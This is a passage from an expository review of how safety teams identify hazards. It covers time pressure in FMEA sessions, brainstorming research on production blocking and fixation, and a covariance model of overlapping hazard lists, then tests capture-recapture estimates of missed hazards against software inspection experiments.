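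A short session may also change what kind of hazard a team finds. The radiotherapy seminar run by Okamoto and colleagues gave its groups 180 minutes to list failures, score them, think of countermeasures and present the results. The organisers cut the scoring scale from ten points to five to save time. The groups listed mostly common failures, which Okamoto and colleagues attribute partly to the limited discussion. This is plausible, because familiar problems tend to come up first and unusual ones would need more time. But the seminar didn't include a longer session for comparison.

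The Finnish figures in the table come from Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*. They introduced FMEA to a university hospital's department for children and adolescents, which had never used a similar method. Over six months, staff proposed 19 processes for analysis, and teams completed eight. Lack of time prevented seven of the other 11. For three, the person in charge thought an analysis was unnecessary, and for the last, the unit was interested but found no suitable process.

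Time also affected who took part. Färlin-Helin and colleagues found it difficult to assemble larger groups, and the teams had only three to six members, including the researcher who led every meeting. Doctors took part in two of the eight analyses. One team held its second meeting online because its members could not find a time to meet in person. The teams found fewer failures and spent less time than those in earlier studies, although they had no time limit.

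Longer meetings in the study did not reliably uncover more failures. Four analyses took three hours each and found six, six, seven and 11 failures. The processes analysed ranged from glass bottles for breast milk to a new electronic record system, so differences between them may have affected the count more than an extra half-hour did.

Failing to analyse a process at all is a larger loss than leaving a few items off a list. Yet the eight completed analyses took only about 100 hours of staff time in total, or 13 hours each, counting team size multiplied by hours and excluding preparation. At that rate, the seven analyses that staff had no time for would have taken about 90 hours, in a department with 410 employees. The staff may well have had no free afternoon in common, but managers can change schedules and priorities more easily than the attention span of a tired team.

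## Creativity: studies of producing ideas alone and in groups

Even an alert team with plenty of time can record only the hazards that someone thinks of. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, describes several oil spills in Alaska that began when the drain valves of storage tanks opened for no obvious reason. People suspected mechanical failure or vandalism, but the cause was ice falling from the tops of the tanks onto the valves' horizontal handles. A HAZOP team would probably have asked why a drain valve might open by accident, but it would have found this cause only if someone had thought of falling ice.

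In safety analysis, creativity means producing many varied ideas, some of them unusual, about what could actually go wrong. Psychologists call producing many ideas divergent thinking and measure it with exercises such as the Alternate Uses task, in which people list uses for an everyday object like a brick. Researchers count the answers and rate how original they are. Convergent thinking means choosing the best answer, and it has its own tests, such as finding one word that links three others. A safety team needs both, since it has to think of a possible cause, such as ice turning a handle, and then judge whether it could really happen.

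No researcher seems to have given safety analysts a creativity test and then counted the hazards they found. The evidence that hazard analysis depends on creativity is therefore indirect and comes mostly from experiments in which students brainstormed about everyday problems.

### Inventive people and long lists

The closest study to a direct test used a personality questionnaire. Fleming and England, in *Anchor-based Goals and Personality Effects on Hazard Identification in Risk Assessment*, asked 72 people, mostly young students, to read descriptions of four jobs (mechanic, hairdresser, newsagent and nightclub security) and list the hazards in each. Two raters compared the answers with a list of 46 hazards, adding any valid ones the researchers had missed. The questionnaire measured five traits, and the closest to creativity was openness to experience, which includes items such as "is inventive".

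Openness had almost no correlation with the number of hazards a person found (0.05). After Fleming and England allowed for the other traits, openness had a weak positive link that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Conscientiousness had a clearer effect, with a correlation of 0.26. Conscientious people also wrote more, and their advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the length of their answers, so they probably found more hazards largely because they persisted longer.

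One sentence in the instructions affected how many hazards people found more than any trait did. It told half the participants that experts usually find at least two hazards in each description, and the other half that experts usually find at least eight. The first half found 11.0 hazards on average and the second half 15.5, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The high number probably raised the count, rather than the low number reducing it. Every participant saw one of the two numbers, but four people who tried the task beforehand without any number averaged 2.5 hazards per description, close to the low group's 2.75 and well below the high group's 3.9.

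This is weak evidence that creativity is unimportant. The students rated their own inventiveness, and those ratings may not be accurate. The scoring also gave a rare hazard no more credit than an obvious one, so a student who thought of something like the falling ice would have gained one point, the same as a student who mentioned a wet floor. Creativity could matter a great deal for finding unusual hazards and barely change the total.

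### Groups against pooled lists

Safety analysts usually work in groups, partly because they expect the members to prompt ideas in one another. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on what others said and hold back criticism. He wrote in 1957 that, under these rules, the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

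Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later. They had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They combined the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting each repeated idea once. This makes the comparison fair because both sides had four people working for the same amount of time. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups' lists.

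Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments comparing groups that met with individuals who worked alone and whose ideas were then pooled. The pooled individuals did better in 18. The other four experiments, all with groups of only two people, found no difference. Diehl and Stroebe then ran three comparisons with groups of four, in which pooled individuals produced about 2.7, 2.0 and 1.9 times as many ideas as groups that met. Whether people worked alone or together accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in the number of ideas. Each condition had only two or three groups, but an effect this large can be detected with few groups.

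In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe had an assistant rate each idea for originality and feasibility. They counted an idea as good if it got the top score on one scale and at least the second-highest on the other, which is close to what a safety team wants from a candidate. Average quality was about the same whether people worked alone or in groups, so the longer pooled lists from people working alone also contained more good ideas (9.5 against 2.5). *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the number and the quality of ideas across 69 groups of three to eight people. Some of that correlation may be automatic, if a group with more ideas collects more points for quality.

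Neither training nor a realistic setting seems to remove the gap. In *The Effects of Training on Brainstorming*, Blomstrom (2000) gave some participants about seven minutes of training and others about 15. Training raised the number of ideas, and the longer training helped interacting groups more than the shorter training did, but pooled individuals still outperformed them. In *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting*, Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson (2008) studied employees, not students, working on a difficult problem that their own organisation faced. Individuals produced at least as many ideas as groups that exchanged theirs by computer.

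### Waiting for a turn

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for the gap. People in a group might make less effort because nobody can tell who contributed what. They might keep ideas to themselves for fear of looking foolish. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, an effect psychologists call production blocking.

Lack of effort explained little of the gap between groups and people working alone. When Diehl and Stroebe told participants that their ideas would be assessed individually, people produced more, but groups still fell far behind. Fear of judgement had a larger effect, at least on people working alone. Students who believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, or that other students would watch a video of them in class, produced about 26 ideas on each topic, while students who expected no audience produced 47. But in a further experiment,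 being judged did not affect groups and individuals differently enough to explain the gap.

To test blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put four people in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights. When one person spoke, a light came on in every room, and it went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. Some participants could speak only when all the lights were off, as if they were in a meeting. Others saw the same lights but were free to ignore them. In each 15-minute session, participants suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany.

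| Arrangement | Had to wait for a turn | Heard the others | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait to speak roughly halved the output. Whether people could hear one another made no significant difference, so listening to others neither helped nor caused the loss. The groups did not run out of time to speak either, since talk filled only 73% of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that a delay between having an idea and saying it disrupts the thinking that would have produced the next one. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of this research, supports that explanation.

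Other psychologists put more weight on social pressure. They combined the published experiments and found that groups fell further behind people working alone when an experimenter was in the room, which taking turns can't easily explain. Critics replied that too few experiments had varied these conditions directly. Both explanations matter for safety meetings because they call for different remedies. Having everyone write down their ideas reduces blocking, but people who are afraid to speak may need their manager to leave.

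Fear of speaking up is probably a bigger problem at work than in the laboratory, because a student will soon forget making a silly suggestion, while an engineer who points out a hazard may be criticising a colleague's design in front of their boss. *Guidelines for the identification of hazards* (de Jong, 2004) gives advice on hazard meetings for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, based largely on experience at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. Its rules include inviting pilots and controllers who had no part in developing the operation under study, and keeping their superiors out of the room.

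Diehl and Stroebe's groups typically ran out of ideas before the end of the session, even though people working alone on the same topic produced about twice as many. A safety team that has run out of ideas may therefore be wrong to conclude that it has found nearly every hazard. De Jong argues that production falls during a session because people get stuck on certain types of hazard, and says that a short break brings it back to its initial level. The recommended programme has four half-hour sessions separated by ten-minute breaks, far shorter than a typical HAZOP day.

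### What a safety meeting does besides producing ideas

A safety meeting differs from the laboratory task in ways that could make blocking either better or worse. Turner timed each line of the worksheet in a two-day HAZOP of an offshore platform, which 14 people attended. Turner recorded 201 lines in 11 hours and 35 minutes:

- 104 described a new and fully developed hazard
- 26 were partly copied from earlier lines
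- 45 only referred back to an earlier line
- 26 recorded that the team had found no hazard

The HAZOP team took about three and a half minutes per line, while Diehl and Stroebe's group in one room produced a new idea every 16 seconds. The HAZOP team was slower because it also had to work out consequences, check safeguards and agree on recommendations. An engineer who thinks of a second hazard while the others are discussing a relief valve may have to remember it for several minutes rather than a few seconds. The team was also large, with fourteen people, and the gap between groups and people working alone in laboratory studies grows with group size. de Jong regards six as the maximum for a hazard brainstorm.

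The laboratory task, however, leaves out one of the best reasons for meeting, which is to combine what different people know. Anyone can suggest a way to reduce unemployment without knowing what the others know. In the water heater example, suppose the installer knows that the thermometer sits near the bottom of the tank, and the programmer knows that the controller treats its reading as the temperature of the outflow. Neither would write down the hazard when working alone, so they have to talk to each other to find it.

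In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering about 4,800 groups and found that teams performed better when their members shared more information. Few if any of these teams were looking for hazards, though, and a team may share more because it is already working well.

Discussion also matters more as the facts narrow the range of possible answers. McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004), in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, asked people to work out a hidden rule from a growing set of examples. Four people working alone, with their suggestions pooled, proposed more possible rules than a group of four, but their lead shrank late in the task, when each suggestion had to fit many examples. Every cause a HAZOP team suggests similarly has to fit the drawing, so the advantage of pooled lists is probably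 smaller in safety analysis than in the laboratory, though nobody has measured by how much.

McGlynn and colleagues also found that people, including those who had worked alone, considered group brainstorming more effective than individual brainstorming. The staff in the warfarin workshops who thought they had found the most serious hazards may have had a similar impression. Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether to hold a meeting or collect separate lists.

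Software engineers often review a program by reading it alone and then meeting to compare notes, and they have tested what the meeting adds. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection*, a thesis with two experiments on COBOL programs, reports that groups found more real defects than the average individual, but not more than the same number of individuals whose lists were pooled. The groups did, however, throw out many of the false alarms that individuals had raised. Other experiments on software reviews have produced the same pattern, and estimates of the share of defects first found at the meeting range from about 5% to 25%.

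Throwing out false alarms is riskier in safety analysis. A reviewer can run a program to check whether a suspected defect is real, but an engineer can rarely test whether ice will fall on a valve, so the team has to rely on what seems plausible. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reports that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. If safety teams do the same, the candidates most at risk of rejection are the unusual ones that only one member thought of. De Jong's remedy is to ban criticism and analysis during the meeting and have safety analysts filter the candidates afterwards. This keeps unusual candidates on the list for longer, but the pilots and controllers, who know the operation best, are absent when the analysts decide which ones to drop.

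Organisations also hold brainstorming meetings for reasons besides producing many ideas. *Brainstorming Groups in Context*, a study of the product design firm IDEO, identified six benefits of the firm's brainstorming sessions for the company, its engineers and its clients that laboratory research had ignored. A HAZOP could likewise teach a designer how operators really run the plant, which is a good reason to hold one but not evidence that it finds more hazards.

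Because listing hazards and discussing them suit different arrangements, people can list candidates alone and then meet to combine what they know, correct one another and look for hazards that no single member could have found. The students who analysed the steering lock worked in roughly this order, and their answers improved after discussion. De Jong suggests a lighter version for large groups, with everyone writing down hazards alone for five or ten minutes at the start of each part. A group can also pass sheets of paper round a circle, each person adding a hazard until a sheet has four. These arrangements take little extra effort, and the laboratory evidence for them is strong, but nobody seems to have compared them with an ordinary HAZOP on the same plant.

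### Guide words as prompts

In ordinary brainstorming, people decide for themselves where to look for hazards. Asked what could go wrong with a pipe, they will name whatever comes to mind first, and each answer tends to suggest similar ones, so a blockage leads to a blocked filter and then to a frozen pipe. The guide word "reverse" interrupts this by requiring the team to explain how the liquid could flow backwards. The team still has to find the hazards, but a guide word directs them to possibilities that their previous answers would probably not have suggested.

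The Danish team that added a checklist and the students who used STPA both did better with fixed prompts than without, but the prompts were not the only difference in either case.

Prompts could also widen the search across categories but make it shallower within each one. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reports that people who explore one category of ideas deeply produce more original ideas. A team with hundreds of combinations of pipe and guide word to get through has a strong reason to move on after the first two causes. If so, adding guide words without adding time might make the team miss some of the rarer causes.

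Fleming and England's instruction about experts tells people to keep going without naming a category, so it can't steer them towards one kind of hazard. A facilitator could do the same at no extra cost by asking for five causes of each deviation instead of stopping when the team goes quiet. The team might then fill its worksheet with padding. Fleming and England counted only valid hazards, so their results don't show how much padding the higher number produced.

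### Fixation

In design research, fixation is people's tendency to stay close to a familiar solution or an example they have just seen. A safety team could become fixated on a hazard the facilitator mentions, or on one way of looking at the system.

de Jong is concerned mainly about the second problem. EUROCONTROL's standard method started from the functions of a system, asked how each could fail and then worked out the consequences. de Jong argued that some hazards are nearly impossible to reach this way and called them "functionally unimaginable". For example, an alerting system can be dangerous because it works well, if air traffic controllers come to rely on it too much.

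The main example is a large airport that wanted to let taxiing aircraft cross a runway in use. The plan included a dedicated controller and a system that would raise an alarm if an aircraft entered the runway at the wrong moment. Two brainstorming sessions and a search of incident databases produced about 100 hazards. Some were failures of the new system, such as a late alarm. Others were more surprising. A pilot waiting for the previous aircraft's turbulence to clear might treat the end of the wait as permission to take off. Another pilot might get lost among the taxiways and enter the runway without meaning to cross it.

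The largest risks came from surprising hazards of this kind, and even a perfect alarm and a perfect controller would have done little to reduce them. The developers later produced a version with fewer crossings, a simpler taxiway layout and no alarm system. If they had looked only at how the alarm could fail, they might have spent their effort improving it.

This is a good example of why the range of a search matters more than its length, but it doesn't show that a systematic method would have missed these hazards. NLR did not run a function-by-function session on the same operation, so de Jong was judging what one would have found. A HAZOP of the pilot's route, in which the team asks what happens if the aircraft goes somewhere "other than" its assigned taxiway, would probably have found the hazard of a lost pilot. One of the surprising hazards, a pilot who takes off while tuned to the wrong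 radio frequency, came from an incident database, though the database entries were generally vaguer and less relevant than those from the meetings.

de Jong recommends using both methods and holding the brainstorm first. People who have just spent a day on functional failures will keep producing functional failures, whereas a systematic search proceeds in the same way whatever came before it. If the systematic session has already taken place, different people should do the brainstorming. EUROCONTROL's later guidance, *Identification of Failure Modes, External Events and Hazards*, combines the two approaches. Analysts apply a list of key words and a list of external events to each function, and then brainstorm about abnormal scenarios to find what the lists have missed.

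The recommended order is plausible, but de Jong took it from a conversation with a brainstorming researcher and from general experience, not from an experiment with hazards. Researchers could test it fairly easily by having half the teams brainstorm before a HAZOP and half afterwards, then counting the types of hazard in each brainstorm as well as the total number. A brainstorm held afterwards might produce fewer hazards because the team had already listed the obvious ones, so the comparison would have to cover everything each team found over both sessions.

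Facilitators face the same problem on a smaller scale whenever the conversation stalls. De Jong advises them to name a category the team hasn't covered yet, such as conflicts between a departing aircraft and a vehicle, rather than a specific hazard, which would steer people towards similar ones. Facilitators should prepare these categories from incident records and a small brainstorm of their own, then check afterwards whether the team suggested anything outside them. If everything fits, de Jong thinks the facilitator probably steered the team too hard, though they may have prepared extremely well.

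## How much a second source can add: the mathematics of overlapping lists

When two people list hazards separately, how much the second list adds to the first depends on how many hazards each person finds and whether they tend to miss the same ones. A short formula predicts the gain from these factors. Safety analysts can rarely check the prediction because nobody knows the full set of hazards in a real plant or clinic, but software engineers can plant a known number of faults in a program or document and count how many each reader finds.

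### Two analysts and one set of hazards

Some hazards are easier to think of than others. Most engineers asked about a tank will mention a leak, and few will mention ice falling on a valve handle. Suppose that, for one particular hazard, analyst A has a chance *a* of finding it and analyst B has a chance *b*. If they work separately, the chance that both miss it is

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

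Now average this over all the hazards, writing p for the average of *a* and q for the average of *b*. The average of ab is not simply p × q, because the hazards that are easy for A may also be easy for B. The difference is called the covariance:

C = (average of ab) − pq

C is positive if both analysts tend to find the same hazards easy, negative if one finds easy what the other finds hard, and zero if their strengths are unrelated. The share of hazards that both miss is then (1 − p)(1 − q) + C, so the share that at least one of them finds is

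share found = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) − C

For example, suppose a system has 100 hazards. Analyst A has a 0.9 chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 0.1 chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. Alone, A finds 45 + 5 = 50 on average. The table shows three possible second analysts, each of whom would also find 50 on average alone.

| Second analyst | Chance on easy hazards | Chance on hard hazards | C | Share found together |
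|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as A | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.16 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated strengths | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Opposite strengths | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.16 | 0.91 |

The like-minded analyst mostly finds what A has already found and adds nine hazards, while the analyst with opposite strengths adds 41. Testing each person's skill would not reveal this difference, since all three score 50%.

Adding more like-minded analysts helps only slowly. A third raises the share of hazards found to about 64%, and it would take 16 like-minded analysts to match the pair with opposite strengths. A weak analyst with different strengths can add more than a good one with the same strengths. Someone who finds 10% of the easy hazards and 50% of the hard ones finds only 30% overall, but together with A finds 73%, compared with 59% for A and a like-minded analyst.

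Lists can also differ when the analysts know the same things. The like-minded pair share 41 hazards on average, and each lists nine that the other lacks. Those 18 entries are due to chance and are not evidence of complementary expertise. A second session with the same team would likewise add a few hazards and leave most of the hard ones missing.

### Problems that everybody sees and problems that one person sees

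The formula matters most when hazards differ a lot in how hard they are to find. Evidence that they do comes from usability testing, in which evaluators watch people use a product and list whatever gives them trouble. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions. Together they listed 93 problems, of which 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one.

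Those percentages imply that each evaluator found roughly half of the 93 problems. If every problem had been equally easy to spot, at most about 9% would have been found by all four evaluators, and at most about 35% by only one. The real lists had far more problems in both groups, as one would expect if some problems were easy to spot and others hard. One unusually thorough evaluator could explain why so many problems were on only one list, but not why so many were on all four.

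Evaluators agreed more about serious problems. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, report that all four evaluators found 41% of the severe problems, while 22% were on only one list. A second evaluator would therefore add proportionally fewer severe problems than minor ones. The warfarin workshops showed no sign of this pattern, though their numbers were small.

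Each evaluator also picked the ten problems they considered most severe from the combined list. No problem was on all four top-ten lists. Eleven were on more than one, including four that only one or two evaluators had originally detected. Some evaluators had probably missed a problem while watching the tapes and then recognised its importance once a colleague had written it down. If so, a second list can help even people who would not have thought of the problems on it themselves.

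*The evaluator effect*, a later review of 11 studies of three common usability methods, found large differences between evaluators in every setting covered. These differences occurred among novices and experienced evaluators, for cosmetic and severe problems, and for simple and complex products.

Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 results and measured agreement as the earlier comparison of safety teams did, by dividing the number of shared problems by the number of distinct problems. The median agreement was 27%, with a range of 4% to 75%. In the study with the lowest figure, four teams reported 162 problems with a calendar program, and only one was on every team's list. The median was higher, at 59%, in the nine results where evaluators had watched the same participants. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* later brought the number of such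 controlled studies to 11, and the average fell considerably.

The hospital safety teams, which scored between 14% and 28%, thus seem to agree about as much as usability evaluators do when nobody controls how they work. Some of the disagreement in both fields is probably about wording. Sauro found that only one of the usability studies explained how its researchers decided that two descriptions referred to the same problem.

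### More teams of the same kind

If two like-minded analysts aren't enough, an organisation could use more. Software engineers tested this in the early 1990s under the name N-fold inspection, in which N separate teams read the same document and somebody merges their findings. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) planted a known number of faults in a specification for a railway traffic control system and gave it to nine teams of three students.

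In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report that a single team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine teams together found 77.8%. If every fault had been equally hard to find and each team had missed faults independently of the others, the nine teams would have found 98%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter documents, one for a costume shop's stock system and one for a missile launcher, and got very similar results. In one trial with the costume shop document, seven teams looked for 18 faults. No fault was on every team's list, and three were on none.

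They then fitted a simple model to the results. When they ranked the faults from easiest to hardest, a single team's chance of finding each one fell in a roughly straight line from 0.9 to zero, and stayed at zero for the rest. For final-year students, the line reached zero after about 80% of the faults. Under this model, one such team finds 36% of the faults, two find about 50%, three find about 58%, and no number of teams would find more than 80%.

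The most important claim for safety analysis is that a ceiling exists, but the data don't quite establish it. If each team had a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, seven teams would still all miss it almost half the time. The three faults that nobody found may therefore be very hard to find rather than impossible. With seven to nine teams, the difference hardly matters in practice.

A single team with only one year of study found 20% to 23% of the faults, and seven or eight such teams together reached a ceiling of about 60%. A single senior team found 35% to 39%, so several inexperienced teams found far more than one experienced team, but they spent several times as many hours. Extra time helped much less. Seven senior teams given 40 minutes for the two-page costume shop document did about as well as seven others given 20 minutes. The participants were students, and Kantorowitz and colleagues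 counted only the faults they had planted, so the figures for professionals may differ.

### Using two methods instead of one method twice

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, apply the covariance formula to a programmer's choice between repeating one fault-finding technique and switching to another. They adapted the formula from research on systems that run several versions of the same program. Experiments in the 1980s had found that versions written by separate teams failed together much more often than engineers had hoped.

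Eckhardt and Lee had explained why in 1985. Some situations, such as landing an aircraft in turbulent wind, are harder to program for than others. If one version has failed, the situation was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too, even if the two teams never speak to each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that using several versions does make a system more reliable, but that there is no agreement about how much.

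When somebody applies the same method twice, C becomes the variance across faults in the chance of missing each one, which is never negative. So unless every fault is equally hard to find, the second round finds fewer new faults than it would if misses were unrelated. With two different methods, C can be negative. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two rounds of one method would do as well as two rounds of the other, one round of each does better than either.

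To illustrate this, they used an experiment in which students learnt either to check railway signalling code by reading it or to test it by running it. The 27 checkers and 36 testers whose results counted each looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. These faults had turned up at real signalling contractors. The table shows the average share of faults that people missed.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
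|---|---|---|
| One person checks | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One person tests | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two people check | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people test | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checks and one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if C were zero | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The two methods suited different faults. In program 2, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers missed another. C was −0.038 for this program, so the mixed pair did better than it would have if the two methods' strengths had been unrelated. For program 1, C was slightly above zero, but the mixed pair still did better than two people using the same method.

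Littlewood and colleagues calculated the results for pairs from individuals' success rates, so no real pairs combined their findings. Each program had eight faults, so a different choice of faults could have changed the figures noticeably. The effect is much smaller than in the example with opposite strengths, where C was −0.16.

Littlewood and colleagues then warn that a mixed pair isn't always best. Checkers were poor at finding faults that involved one rule for labelling stretches of track, and testers were better. For a hypothetical program where half the faults were of this kind, they calculate that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. But the calculation uses an average chance for each kind of fault, and they point out that such averages underestimate how many faults are missed when the same method is used twice. Using the chances for individual faults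 instead, two testers would miss about 23% and a mixed pair still about 19%. The warning is correct in principle, but this example doesn't support it.

In safety analysis, a HAZOP followed by an STPA might be the equivalent of checking and testing. The blind test at the nuclear plant suggests that C is low or negative when STPA follows an older method. But nobody seems to have measured each method's chance of finding each hazard, as researchers did in the signalling experiment.

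The formula so far gives trivial and deadly hazards equal weight. Littlewood and colleagues show that it also works if we weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. For a safety analysis, the natural weight would be risk. A second source that adds 20 minor hazards might then be worth less than one that adds a single fatal hazard.

### Estimating how many hazards neither list contains

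Outside an experiment, nobody knows p, q or C. An analyst who has two lists knows only how long they are and how much they overlap. Biologists have a similar problem when they want to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second sample. If half the fish in the second sample have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and for two lists of hazards the formula is

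total = N1 × N2 ÷ overlap

where N1 and N2 are the lengths of the lists. Caseley and colleagues illustrate it with lists of 20 and 30 hazards that have 15 in common, which gives an estimated total of 40. The two lists contain 35 different hazards, so about five would still be missing.

The table applies the formula to three pairs of teams from earlier sections. Potts and colleagues used a version that adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result to correct for small samples. They also counted each partial match as half a match.

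| Comparison | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated number still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, mid-point | 64 | 83.6 | 20 |
| Defence contractors, mid-point, without optional features | 56 | 67.5 | 12 |
| Defence contractors, end | 46 | 46.9 | 1 |
| Warfarin workshops | about 110 | about 190 | 80 |
| Antibiotic teams | 83 | 147 | 64 |

By this estimate, each defence contractor had found 85% to 87.5% of the hazards by the end, and together they had found 98%. Caseley and colleagues suggest that finding around 85% of hazards early in a project may be reasonable. The Ministry of Defence still told the winning contractor about some hazards it might have overlooked.

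The warfarin estimate depends heavily on how one treats partial matches. The total rises to about 260 if they don't count and falls to about 150 if they count in full. The estimated number of risks that neither workshop found therefore ranges from about 45 to about 140, before allowing for any other source of error.

### The same overlap can mean different things

The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the other list. In terms of the earlier symbols, it assumes that C is zero. With N hazards, the expected overlap is N × (pq + C), so the estimate comes out at roughly

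true total × pq ÷ (pq + C)

The three pairs of analysts in the first example show how much this matters. There are 100 hazards, and each analyst finds 50.

| Second analyst | Shared | Found together | Estimated total | Estimated still missing | Really still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| Unrelated strengths | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Opposite strengths | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

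The like-minded pair would conclude that their search was nearly complete, although they had missed 41 hazards, while the pair with opposite strengths would conclude that they had barely started, although they had missed only nine.

Caseley and colleagues illustrate the danger with a case in which one team lists 30 hazards and the other lists 20, all of which are also on the longer list. The formula gives a total of 30, so the longer list seems complete. It may be, but the second team may instead have worked quickly and listed only the easy hazards, which the first team was bound to find too.

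It is hard to say in which direction the estimates for real teams are wrong. The defence contractors used the same safety standard and similar methods, so they probably had similar blind spots, which would make the estimate of 46.9 too low. But they were designing different equipment, and hazards that exist in only one design reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. The antibiotic teams' differences partly matched their members' jobs, so the teams may have had complementary strengths, which would make the estimate of 147 too high. But both teams left out missed doses, and shared omissions like this make the estimate too low.

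For the antibiotic teams, the formula implies that the combined list contained 83 of 147 failures, or 56%. The list covered a similar share of recorded incidents, 59%, but this may be a coincidence, because there were few incidents and the most common failures were the most likely to be recorded.

Poor matching adds another error. Ecologists often identify animals from DNA in hair or droppings, and a laboratory mistake can make one animal look like two. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which tests capture-recapture on the links inside a computer-checked mathematical proof, the mistake creates a "ghost" that nobody catches again. Ghosts lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap, so the estimate is too high. The estimate is also too high if two teams describe one hazard so differently that a reader counts it twice.

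Statisticians who use the method to check official registers have the same worry. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, note that the basic method assumes records are matched perfectly, and that missed or false matches can bias the result. A false match makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Like-minded teams and missed matches therefore push the estimate in opposite directions. The two effects may cancel out, but nobody could tell from the lists alone.

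### Testing the estimate against a known total

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1970s. At first they planted faults in a program as "marked fish" and counted how many the testers found. Critics objected that planted faults were much easier to find than natural ones. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues instead treated each inspector's list as a separate catch. They applied this to 13 reviews but did not know how many defects the documents really contained. When asked, the inspectors said the estimates seemed plausible. This is weak support, because people who have all missed the same defects will also find a low estimate plausible.

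*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared such estimates with the known number of defects. It used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where 25 software professionals had read specifications for systems such as a cash machine and satellite ground software. Each specification contained between 15 and 29 known defects, and six to eight people had read it separately. Briand and colleagues calculated an estimate for every possible pair of readers, every possible group of three, and so on. Two people had already sorted out duplicate descriptions, so poor matching should not have affected the results much.

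The standard method allows readers to differ in skill but treats all defects as equally hard to find. For pairs, its median error was −45%, so a specification with 29 defects would typically get an estimate of about 16. For groups of three, the median error was −34%. The like-minded analysts in the example had a similar error, estimating 61 hazards when there were 100.

The figure for pairs is probably somewhat too pessimistic. The method produced no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs, apparently because they had found no defects in common and the formula would divide by zero. No overlap suggests a very large number of defects, so including these pairs as very high estimates would have brought the median closer to zero. However, failing to produce an estimate for a fifth of all pairs is itself a weakness of the method.

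Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the standard method gives low estimates. They attribute this to assumptions that real software work doesn't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience.

Briand and colleagues tried a simpler correction, multiplying each estimate by a fixed factor based on past errors. For pairs, this removed most of the error on average but increased the variance two- to fourfold. Very low estimates were still too low after the correction, and estimates that had been about right became too high.

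More elaborate models are more realistic because they allow some defects to be harder to find than others. However, two readers' lists contain too little information to show how much the difficulty varies. For pairs of readers, one of these models had a median error of −52%. Another was closer to the truth on average but occasionally gave about four times the real number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With four or more, they recommend a model that allows for differences in difficulty. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review of the field, found that most studies recommend the same model, but that the field still lacked experience of using it in practice.

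Even a poor estimate might help someone decide whether to look again. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, simulated code inspections by pairs and found that using the estimate to decide whether to reinspect was better than never reinspecting. But that is a low standard, and although they report that the model works well when its assumptions hold, those assumptions often fail in real inspections.

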